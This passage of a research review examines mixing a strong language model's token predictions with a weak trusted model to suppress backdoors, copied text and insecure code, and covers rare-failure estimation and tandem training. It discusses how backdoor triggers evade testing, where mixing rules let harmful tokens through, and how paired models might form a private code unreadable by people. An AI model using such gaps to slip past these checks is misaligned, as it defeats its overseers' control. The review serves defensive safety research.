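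A strong and a weak model normally differ in size, so the comparison between the two sizes of Pythia is the most relevant, although both are tiny by current standards. The typical effect was small, but in one run the student's preference rose by 45 points. A shared base model greatly increases the risk of transfer, but transfer can happen without one. Tang and colleagues also found that a trait can pass to the student partly through how often the teacher uses each number. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect.

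Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. However, Tang and colleagues also saw it when they trained all of a Pythia model's parameters.

Filtering the data is not a reliable remedy. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 points, and the preference transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Earlier work reviewed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* suggests that ordinary prose also transfers traits between model families more readily than numbers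 do. The safest choice is therefore a weak model that has never been trained on the strong model's output.

### The weak model continues someone else's text

In most mixing methods, the weak model predicts the next token of an answer that the strong model has largely written. Its predictions may be less safe there than on its own text (the prefix problem), because a model tends to continue in the direction a passage has already taken.

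Suppose the weak model, writing alone, begins a program with a risky design once in 1,000 attempts and follows that opening with a security hole 90% of the time. It then produces the hole this way in 0.09% of programs. Now suppose the strong model nearly always chooses the risky design, and the opening consists of five tokens, each about four times as probable under the strong model as under the weak one. CLEANGEN accepts all five because its threshold for that ratio is 20. After that opening, the weak model itself is likely to write the insecure line, and the hole appears in about 90% of programs.

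A limit on the whole answer handles this case much better. With a limit of 10, the probability of the opening and the hole together is at most 0.9%, ten times what it is when the weak model writes alone. This limit accounts for the opening because it is calculated by multiplying the weak model's probabilities for every token from the start of the answer. But the problem returns in a long conversation if each answer has its own limit, because the strong model's earlier answers become part of the prompt, and nothing limits how much they raise the weak model's probability of causing harm in the next answer.

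Earlier text can strongly affect what small models write. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested ten code models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The models rarely wrote vulnerable code on ordinary tasks, but usually did when the code they were continuing contained an insecure instruction. The two results come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. An explicit instruction would also normally influence a model more than a half-finished program would.

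A single token can sometimes lead a model to answer a dangerous request. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found that one model would do so after opening its response with the odd token "IAA". The token had a low probability, so ordinary testing would almost never have revealed this.

Testing the weak model on its own answers is therefore enough for a limit on the whole answer. If a rule judges each token separately, testers should also have the weak model continue partial answers from the strong model.

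### Measuring very rare failures

An operator can calculate exactly how likely the weak model is to produce one known text, such as a page of a novel. A category such as "insecure code" contains too many possible answers for an exact calculation, so the operator has to estimate its probability.

The simplest method is to draw many answers and count the failures. If *n* independent answers contain no failure, the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard statistical technique, gives an upper limit on the failure rate of

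1 − 0.025^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. This is about 3.7/n when *n* is large. A thousand clean answers show only that the rate is probably below 0.37%, and showing that it is below one in a billion would take about 3.7 billion clean answers to the same prompt. In Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, a budget of 1,000 tokens paid for so few answers that the upper limits were between 4% and 28%, even though none of the answers was harmful.

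Importance sampling estimates a model's failure rate by drawing answers from a second model that fails more often. The tester weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second one. Suppose the second model fails in 100 of 1,000 answers, and each of those failures is 100,000 times less probable under the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the second model by altering the original's internal state to make harmful answers more likely. The estimate will usually be too low if the original has a kind of failure that the second model almost never produces.

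Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, instead mixes the two models. Its developers took weighted averages of the logits of Qwen 3 4B and a version that had lost its tendency to refuse, and measured how often each mixture complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's weight increased, so extending the line to a weight of 1 gives an estimate for the original model alone. For example, if the mixture complies 10% of the time at a weight of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the estimate is one in 100,000.

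The developers took requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and tested whether this method could identify the ones it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. But the straight line is only an empirical pattern, and the test did not cover rates far below one in 100,000. In the example, if the rate fell twice as fast on the logarithmic scale after a weight of 0.8, the true figure would be one in 10 million.

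Nazeri and colleagues' own method proves a lower bound on the failure rate rather than an upper bound. It searches the tree of possible answers, starting with branches that look likely to become harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, so the total can't exceed the true rate. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, where an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals, a search of 1,000 tokens proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million. The method can refute a claim that a model fails only once in a billion answers to a prompt, but it can't confirm one, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

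None of these methods can establish a failure rate of one in a billion for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. They measure failures on the prompts that the tester supplies, and a backdoored model may never fail on those prompts but fail almost every time the trigger is present. Testing every possible trigger is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 sequences of just three tokens. Importance sampling and logit path extrapolation also need a model in which the failure is common, and removing a model's tendency to refuse would not necessarily reveal a planted security flaw. The tester must also recognize the failure. If the classifier misses one kind of flaw, the measured rate for that flaw will be zero no matter how many answers the tester checks.

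Any argument for such a low rate must therefore rest on how the weak model was made. For example, if its training data never contained a particular random 16-digit number, we have good reason to expect the model to produce that number only by chance.

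## How much capability does the mixing cost?

Mixing can keep most of a strong model's ability if that model still generates the tokens its advantage depends on. These tokens often make up less than a tenth of an answer. But they are also where the two models' predictions differ most, so a rule that replaces tokens based on that difference can remove the advantage along with the hidden behavior. The loss of ability should therefore grow with the gap in ability between the models, though most of the evidence comes from closely related pairs.

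### Why skill and hidden harm are hard to separate

A strong model outperforms a weak one only by giving good answers a higher probability. Suppose a mixing rule caps the probability m of every whole answer at A times its probability p_W under the weak model. If C is the set of correct answers to a problem, then m(C) ≤ A × p_W(C), so A must be at least m(C)/p_W(C). The same A also limits how much more likely any harmful answer can be than under the weak model.

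In the programming test of Anchored Decoding, TinyComma solved 1.8% of the problems and the mixture solved 48.8%, about 27 times as many. No rule with a whole-answer cap below about 27 could have matched that result. A cap of 27 would also let a flaw that TinyComma writes once in 10,000 programs appear as often as once in 370.

That cap corresponds to only 3.3 nats per answer, but this is a minimum, reached only if the strong model does nothing except pick out the correct programs among those the weak model might have written. In practice a strong model also uses different phrasing and variable names, which uses up divergence without improving the answer. Anchored Decoding allowed 1.5 nats per token.

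He and colleagues acknowledge that their limit may suppress rare facts that only the strong model can supply. Still, divergence does help identify copying. They had Llama 3.1 70B write 50 tokens after each of 540 openings, split equally among copyrighted novels, requests for biographies, and story prompts posted on Reddit after the model's training cutoff. The largest divergences from TinyComma were most common after the novels, but a subtle security flaw might not cause a large divergence.

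### Where the strong model's advantage lies

The best evidence comes from research on faster decoding. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1 family, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. At each position in 7.6 million tokens of the large model's output, it checked which token the small model would have chosen next. The small model's first choice differed from the large model's token at only 10.8% of positions.

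Many of these differences were harmless, such as "let us" instead of "let's". To find the others, the researchers had the large model finish the sentence from each of the two tokens, and a third model judged whether the two versions differed in meaning. The meanings diverged for 4.9% of all tokens. The share was 2.8% in math, 4.7% in code and 9.7% in question answering, which depends more on knowledge.

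R2R uses these labels to train a router, a network with 56 million parameters that reads the small model's internal state and predicts whether its next token would change the reasoning. If the router predicts a change, the large model writes that token instead, and the small model then continues. The table shows the accuracy of each model alone and of the combination.

| Benchmark | Small model | R2R | Large model | Tokens from the large model |
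|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 12% | 55% | 57% | 12% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9% | 39% | 45% | 11% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8% | 44% | 46% | 15% |

On average, R2R kept 92% of the large model's accuracy. The result depended heavily on which tokens the large model wrote. When Fu and colleagues retrained the router to call the large model wherever the two models differed at all, accuracy on AIME fell from 55% to 40%, even though the large model wrote slightly more of the tokens.

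In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about a single model before and after training. They compared the base version of Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version used a cautious recipe called SimpleRL, and the other used DAPO, which permits larger changes and produced a better model.

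Their switching rule uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two models' KL divergences from an equal mixture of them. When the divergence exceeds a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 in these tests, the other model chooses the token. These thresholds are fairly low. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.6, the other gives it 0.3, and both give the rest to a second token, the divergence is 0.046.

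The researchers had the base model write the answer while the trained model supplied the tokens at points of high divergence, then repeated the test with the roles reversed. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME problems, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Trained version | Who writes most of the answer | Tokens swapped | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
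| SimpleRL | Base model | 3.9% (38 tokens) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 5.0% (29 tokens) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 7.8% (280 tokens) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 10.1% (173 tokens) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Results on the 2025 problems were similar, with 1.5% to 9.9% of tokens swapped. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive. The base model's replacements mostly made sense in context, but they still led to faulty reasoning.

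In the second direction, the strong model writes and a weaker one chooses the token wherever they disagree, which is effectively a safety rule. Changing just 5–10% of tokens this way removed the whole benefit of the training.

Replacing tokens regardless of whether the models disagree seems to do much less damage. In an experiment from *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning alternated reasoning steps with the same model from before that training. The pair kept 94.3% of the trained model's solo score on competition math, where the score is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the original Qwen3 model may already have been able to solve many of these problems, so its steps would have done less harm.

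### Can mixing spare the skill and remove the harm?

If the strong model's advantage comes from so few tokens, the weak model can write nearly all the rest. R2R shows that this saves a lot of computing, but it helps safety less, because the strong model still writes the tokens that determine the answer. At R2R's rate for programming, the strong model would write about 33 tokens of a 300-token program. That could be enough to insert a line like the stray one in the CLEANGEN experiments, which was only a few tokens long.

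R2R's router uses only information from the weak model, and control returns to that model after each token, so the strong model can't control when it is called or write a long phrase by itself. This would probably disrupt a backdoor that inserts a fixed sentence. It would do little about a harm that depends on one choice, such as md5 in the password example, because the weak model may well be uncertain at that point and the router would then call the strong one. These are inferences from how the method works, since neither R2R nor *Sparse but Critical* tested a model with a backdoor.

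A replacement rule with a high threshold is another way to limit the loss of capability. CLEANGEN can replace a token only if the weak model gives it a probability of 5% or less, and the tokens behind the reasoning gains rarely had such low probabilities under the base model. At points of high divergence, more than 80% of the DAPO model's top choices were among the base model's top three, and only about 5% had a probability below 1% under the base model. For SimpleRL, almost none did. CLEANGEN would therefore keep most of these tokens, which is consistent with the small losses in its own tests. The words inserted by the five backdoors in those tests usually had a probability more than 50 times higher under the strong model than under the weak one.

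This is a good reason to prefer a high threshold, but it may not hold for other pairs. In *Sparse but Critical*, the strong model was the weak one with extra training, which mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the weak model. When Meng and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same base model on written solutions, it diverged from the original at many more positions and more often chose tokens that were unlikely under the base model. A much larger model's extra knowledge would also produce high ratios, while a harmful choice between two common words can have a low one. No threshold can separate useful choices from harmful ones where their ratios overlap, and none of these experiments measured the overlap.

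### What it costs to run two models

Mixing adds little computation when the weak model is much smaller than the strong one. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so adding TinyComma to Llama 3.1 70B raises the total by 2.6%, from 140 billion operations per token to 143.6 billion. He and colleagues measured a larger slowdown, about 10%, because the program has to wait for both models and combine their predictions. The first token took 196 milliseconds instead of 181.

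Mixing needs more memory when the weak model is larger. In the 16-bit format used in these tests, Llama's parameters take about 140 gigabytes and TinyComma's about 3.6. The researchers put each model on its own processor so that both could run at once. In the tests of CLEANGEN on biased models, the weak model was as large as the strong one, which doubles the memory. Each model must also store its own record of the text so far, including the tokens that the other one generated.

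Methods that compare the two distributions at every step can't use less compute than the strong model alone, because that model has to run for every token. R2R can use less, since it calls the large model only occasionally. On AIME it produced 84 tokens per second, compared with 30.5 for the large model.

Switching between models is harder when a server handles many users at once. Servers normally process requests in batches, advancing each request by one token per step. If some requests need the small model and others the large one, the whole batch waits for the slower model. If the server doesn't keep the requests in step, they often have to wait because the model they need has just started on another batch. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs each model as a separate server, which briefly holds incoming requests until enough have arrived to process together. With a Qwen3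 pair of 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and in one case a third model, the system handled between 2 and 64 times as many tokens per second as existing software for the same five routing methods. The wide range suggests that much of the reported slowness of token-level mixing comes from immature software.

Access to the model's probabilities may be the hardest requirement to meet. Anchored Decoding works with any model whose logits are available, but a customer who receives only finished text from an online service cannot use it. Only the developer could apply it to such a model.

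### Combining models with different vocabularies

Token-level mixing requires the two models to share a vocabulary, which usually rules out a weak model from another developer. This reduces safety, because another developer's model is less likely to share the strong model's flaws.

The byte-level version of Anchored Decoding solves the problem exactly. It converts each model's next-token distribution into probabilities for the next byte, which has only 256 possible values. Suppose a model gives "sha256" a probability of 0.3, "sha1" 0.1 and "md5" 0.6. The next byte is then "s" with probability 0.4 and "m" with probability 0.6. If the program draws "s", only the first two tokens remain possible when it draws the next byte. (The full procedure also accounts for the different ways of splitting the same text into tokens.) Both models now assign probabilities to the same set of outcomes, so the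 limit on KL divergence works as before, but an answer takes about four times as many steps.

He and colleagues tested this version on five pairs. The weak models were TinyComma and Comma 7B, a larger model trained on openly licensed text. The table shows the best factuality and fluency scores among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying.

| Strong model | Weak model | Weak model alone | Mixture |
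|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comma 7B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Comma 7B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Comma 7B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.56 / 4.46 |

The mixtures were far more accurate than the weak models, and the Llama 3.1 pair did about as well as the token-level version had with TinyComma.

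*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) translates approximately between vocabularies to make specialized models refuse harmful requests. At each step, the program takes a small safety-trained model's 50 most likely tokens, turns each into text, and searches the larger model's vocabulary for a single token with the same text. It averages the two models' probabilities for the matches. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the small model's tokens have no match, and the program normally drops them.

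By default, this mixing covers only the first six tokens. The program starts three answers this way, the larger model finishes them alone, and another small model picks the safest. Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5 3B to steer five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them from other families. The average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, which has longer and more disguised requests, it rose by only 1.5 percentage points, to 21.0%.

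Mixing reduced measured ability only slightly. DeepSeek-Math fell from 77.0% to 76.6% on grade-school math, and a medical model fell from 13.1% to 12.7% on medical questions. The medical result is weak evidence, because the model had almost no ability to lose. Both results also come from the setting that starts only one answer, and in either setting the larger model writes most of a long answer by itself. However, Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 5.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest to refusing 40.0%, and decoding took about twice as much work with one answer and five times as much with three.

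### How the cost should grow

Two measurements are relevant to the gap in ability between the strong and weak models. In *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO improved the base model's accuracy on the 2024 problems by about 37 percentage points, and SimpleRL improved it by about 17. Recovering DAPO's gain required swapping twice the share of tokens needed for SimpleRL's, and seven times as many tokens in total, partly because DAPO's answers were longer. In the tests of logit averaging on Pythia models, a larger clean partner preserved much more of the strong model's ability for the same protection.

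He and colleagues also conclude that mixing loses less capability when the weak model is stronger, but their scores support this only slightly. Replacing TinyComma with Comma 7B raised factuality by 0.01 with Qwen and not at all with Llama 4. It raised fluency by 0.03 with both. Perhaps the limits in these tests were loose enough that the choice of weak model hardly mattered.

The effect of answer length mostly has to be inferred. A longer answer needs a larger budget if the models keep disagreeing at the same rate. R2R's answers on AIME averaged 18,400 tokens, of which the large model wrote about 2,300. If each of those were only twice as probable under the large model as under the small one, they would use about 1,600 nats. A limit that allows no answer to be more than ten times as probable as it is under the weak model gives a budget of 2.3 nats, enough for only three such tokens.

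Replacement rules have a related problem with false alarms. Suppose a rule replaces 5% of tokens, and each replacement has a 1% chance of ruining a correct solution. A 200-token answer would have ten replacements and a 90% chance of staying correct, while a 10,000-token answer would have 500 replacements and less than a 1% chance. Reasoning models can notice and correct mistakes, so they should do better, and the pair that alternated steps on competition math clearly did. But nobody has published a curve of accuracy against answer length for a fixed safety rule, so the size of the effect is a guess.

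### Which models have been tested

Most tests use open models with about 70 billion parameters or fewer. The largest strong models in the main experiments are Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 expert subnetworks and uses 17 billion parameters for each token. The four examples of two-model "safe decoding" in Wang and colleagues' survey all use Llama 2 or Code Llama. The survey's table also includes CITER, a token router that pairs Qwen2 models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on commonsense and science questions.

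None of these experiments used a current frontier model. Such a model would differ from a small curated one far more than the two models in each pair above differ from each other, so mixing them should reduce capability the most.

The experiments also did not test long tasks with a safety rule in place. R2R allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens but had no safety rule, and the main tests of Anchored Decoding stopped at 200 tokens. None of the experiments gave the mixture a long agent task, in which a model uses tools and acts on the results over many turns. In such a task, a replaced token could change a command or a file that every later step depends on.

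## Can a strong model be trained to share its answers with a weak one?

A strong model can learn to write answers that a weak model is able to continue, and in some math experiments it has done so with almost no loss of accuracy. The method, called tandem training, has the two models take turns writing one answer and rewards the strong model when the joint answer is correct. Mixing could then harm answers less, because the strong model would have learned to work with the weak model's words. Researchers have tested the method only on math problems, and never on a model with hidden behavior.

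### Strong and weak partners in chess

The idea comes from chess. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) staged games between two teams, each with one strong engine and one weak one. A coin toss before each move decided which of a team's engines would play it, and the two could not consult each other. The usual strong engine was Leela, an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

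A strong move can be a mistake in this game if it leads to a position that only a strong player can handle. One of the engines that Hamade and colleagues built therefore looks two turns ahead and averages over the possible coin tosses. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team (counting a draw as half a win), although the engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. On average, its moves reduced the probability of winning by 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.16 for Leela's moves. But its weak partner's moves reduced it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

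Another engine was a version of Leela trained on games between such teams, the approach researchers later adapted to language models. It also beat Leela's team, partly by setting traps for the other team's weak player, but it had no measurable effect on the quality of its own partner's next move. The engines designed for Maia lost when Hamade and colleagues paired them with a different engine, Stockfish, weakened to Maia's level. A language model has no opponent to trap, but it could become just as dependent on one partner.

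### How tandem training works

*Tandem Training for Language Models* starts from the concern that a model rewarded only for correct answers has no incentive to reason in a way that others can follow. Rewarding intelligible reasoning directly would require defining it, so the paper proposes a practical test. A strong model's solution is intelligible to a weak model if random handoffs to the weak model do not make the solution fail. The paper calls this property handoff robustness.

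Each training answer takes five steps:

1. Both models read the problem and the answer so far, and each draws a next token from its own distribution.
2. If the active model's token would begin a new word, the program tosses a fair coin to decide which model is active from that point. Otherwise the same model stays active.
3. The program adds the active model's token to the answer, and both models continue from there.
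4. When the answer is complete, the program compares its final number with the known solution.
5. If the joint answer is correct, the training algorithm makes the strong model more likely to write it. The weak model never changes.

If the models could switch at any token, one might have to finish a word the other had begun. Switching only between reasoning steps would avoid this, but the strong model could then complete a whole step alone. Switching at word boundaries keeps words intact and still allows frequent handoffs. A turn lasts two words on average, and the chance that the strong model writes any given run of ten words alone is about one in a thousand. After training, the strong model normally writes without the weak one.

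### The first experiments on language

The experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and two versions of Llama 2 7B. The strong model had extra training on GSM8K and solved 39% of the test problems, while the weak model was the ordinary chat version and solved 24%. The strong model had also learned from its training data to repeat every calculation inside double angle brackets. The weak model never did this, so the notation was an easily measured example of private jargon.

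| Model | Answers with the notation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | None | 24% |
| Strong model before tandem training | 99% | 39% |
| After 20 updates | 0% | 33% |
| Later in training | 0% | About 30% |
| With an improved training algorithm | 0% | About 40% |

With the basic algorithm, the strong model eventually lost about 9 percentage points, or 60% of its lead over the weak one. Taking turns was probably not the main cause, because the strong model's accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%, when it trained with the same algorithm but wrote every answer alone. The algorithm discarded incorrect answers, which the researchers suspect shifted training toward easier problems. The improved version also learned from incorrect answers and gave less weight to the weak model's words. The researchers chose its settings by how many problems the pair solved together, without looking at the notation.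 This is encouraging because an operator would rarely know in advance which of a model's habits to measure.

The strong model kept using the notation in 99% of its answers when it trained alone, so tandem training must have removed it. But *Tandem Training for Language Models* does not fully settle why. In the main experiments, the strong model learned from every word of a correct joint answer, including those its partner had written, so it may have copied its partner's style. The notation still disappeared in the improved version, which gave the partner's words only a fifth of the usual weight, but even that weight may be enough for some copying.

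Other experiments paired models that used different languages. When the weak model's instructions were in German, French or Serbian, the strong model stopped answering in English within 50 updates. When they were in Bulgarian, it took 80. Pairing with the French weak model reduced the strong model's accuracy to between 22% and 24% under the basic algorithm, while the improved algorithm kept it above 30%.

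In another set of tests, both models were chat versions, with instructions in different languages. The strong model usually adopted the other model's language within 20 updates, but it first went through a phase of writing in English, even when neither model's instructions were in English and both sets of instructions forbade it. Early joint answers often began in a mixture of languages, which seemed to confuse the models until they switched to English. Answers that switched were correct more often, so the training rewarded a habit that was harmless but that nobody had intended.

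### Tandem training on competition math

In 2026, researchers applied the method, under the name Tandem RLVR, to a newer model and harder problems. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer deserves a reward. The strong and weak models began as identical copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and only the strong one trained, on about 40,000 competition problems. Mathematical notation can go many tokens without a space, so the researchers also had the coin tossed after 32 tokens without a new word.

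The strong model learned only from the tokens it had written itself, so it could not improve its score by directly copying the weak model's words. This removes the main doubt about the earlier experiments.

After training, the researchers had the strong model alternate reasoning steps with the weak model. The table compares tandem training with the ordinary reinforcement learning described earlier and with a version that adds a penalty for KL divergence from the weak model. Scores again allow four attempts per problem and are averaged over four sets of problems. The last column shows the weak model's average surprisal on the strong model's reasoning, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token.

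| Training | Strong model alone | Alternating steps | Share of score kept | Surprise, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Light divergence penalty | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Heavy divergence penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

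Tandem training left the strong model about as capable on its own as ordinary training did, with a difference of 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. The pair did 2.3 points better after tandem training than after ordinary training. This improvement is real but modest, and ordinary training left little room for a larger one. In a test with random handoffs between steps and eight attempts per problem, tandem training's advantage was 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when the models strictly alternated.

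The light penalty achieved almost nothing, and the heavy one lowered the strong model's score by more than 5 points. A likely reason is that a penalty discourages every departure from the weak model, and Meng and colleagues found that much of a trained model's advantage depends on a few tokens where the divergence is high. Tandem training discourages only departures that tend to make the joint answer fail.

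The strong model's reasoning also became more predictable to the weak one. The weak model's surprisal fell by 8.6%, and the overlap between their next-token distributions, which is also the acceptance rate in exact speculative decoding, rose from 95.7% to 97.2%. Most of the change came at the start of steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works." The ordinarily trained model had come to use many headings and bold labels, while the tandem-trained one used more connecting phrases, such as "This gives."

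These measurements also suggest that tandem training could let the strong model work under a tighter divergence limit. The average log probability ratio between the strong and weak models fell from 0.066 to 0.030 nats per token. This is a rough estimate of the KL divergence, because the program did not sample from the models' full distributions. If it holds over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the strong model would need a budget of about 30 nats instead of 66 to write unconstrained. A budget of 30 nats is still far too large for a strong guarantee against rare harms.

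Tandem training took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8. Running two models roughly halved the speed of generation, but tandem training reached its best result in fewer steps.

### The choice of partner

The two models in Tandem RLVR were unusually well matched, and other pairs could have more trouble working together. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that even models that did well alone did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output.

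In a related method, the strong model hands the problem to the weak one only once. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, cut off the strong model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and rewarded the strong model if a smaller, frozen model could finish the problem correctly from there. Qwen2.5 7B, trained with a 3-billion-parameter partner from the same family, solved 77.0% of a set of competition problems, slightly more than the 76.2% with ordinary training. When trained with a Llama partner of about the same size, it solved 74.0%.

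Llama 3.1 8B lost more accuracy, even with a partner from its own family. On single attempts, it solved 45.0% of the problems, compared with 50.0% after ordinary training. However, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts gave 63.4%, compared with 59.8%, so its answers had become more consistent. The result with Qwen and Llama is more worrying for safety, since operators have good reason to choose a weak model from another developer.

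### Does this make reasoning easier to check?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) provide the best evidence that a strong model might be trained to share its answers with a weak one, in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave small models the beginnings of correct solutions by 12 larger models and measured how often the small models could finish them. They then asked small models to judge whether complete solutions were right.

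On competition math, the larger models whose reasoning was easier for small models to continue were also easier to check. The researchers measured checking by precision, the share of solutions marked wrong that really were wrong. Precision's rank correlation with ease of continuation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural ones. On logic puzzles from law-school admissions tests, precision also rose with ease of continuation, but the small model did not catch a larger share of the errors. On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning, probably because the small models did not know enough science to judge it.

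More capable models did not produce reasoning that was easier for small models to continue. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th for how well small models could continue its work. This is a reason to train for this property deliberately, but Roytburg and colleagues compared existing models and did not train any. They also caution that their results do not show that making reasoning easier to continue would make it easier to check.

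Even when reasoning is clear, it can be hard to tell which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured a step's importance by restarting the model 50 times before the step and 50 times after it, and counting how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two steps began with a question about whether there was an error. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of what was possible. Fine-tuning a model for the task helped a good deal on solutions with wrong answers but much less on those with right ones. A well-hidden security flaw would resemble the harder case, a solution with a right answer, because the program would still work.

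A correct answer under handoff doesn't prove that the weak model understood the reasoning. The weak model may be able to solve the problem without help, or the strong model may repair its mistakes. During tandem training, the weak model writes only two words on average before the strong model takes over, so it often only has to continue a sentence sensibly. Alternating whole steps is a more demanding test, but it still measures only whether the pair reached the right answer.

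### What happens to hidden behavior?

Neither tandem study planted a backdoor or tested for deliberate concealment, and the method's design gives little reason to expect it to remove either. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the training problems, the backdoor never affects a joint answer, so training doesn't directly penalize it. A flaw that does appear may also go unpenalized. For example, if the strong model writes an insecure line in a program, the weak model completes the rest correctly, and the program passes its tests, the strong model receives its full reward.

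Tandem training seems more likely to disrupt a behavior that appears in ordinary answers and needs a long, exact sequence of words, because the weak model would keep interrupting the sequence. The disappearance of the angle brackets only weakly supports this, since they were a harmless habit that the model had no incentive to keep.

The strong model also works alone after training, so nothing limits how far its output can diverge from the weak model's. An operator could keep mixing the two, and the mixture would probably lose less ability than before. But the strong model would have learned what the weak model can easily continue, so the weak model's agreement would be less convincing evidence that an answer is safe.

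*Tandem Training for Language Models* also warns that if the method were extended to train both models at once, the pair might develop a private code, meaning text that is useful to them but that people cannot understand. Keeping the weak model frozen makes this less likely, because it can't learn new conventions. The paper recommends requiring the models to use human language, checking their work with separate verifiers, and auditing them, especially if both are training. A language requirement would catch strange notation but might miss a hidden meaning in ordinary sentences. The paper also suggests rotating among weak models with different abilities and styles, which should make a code harder to establish and reduce the dependence on a single partner that appeared in chess. Neither tandem study of language models tried rotation.
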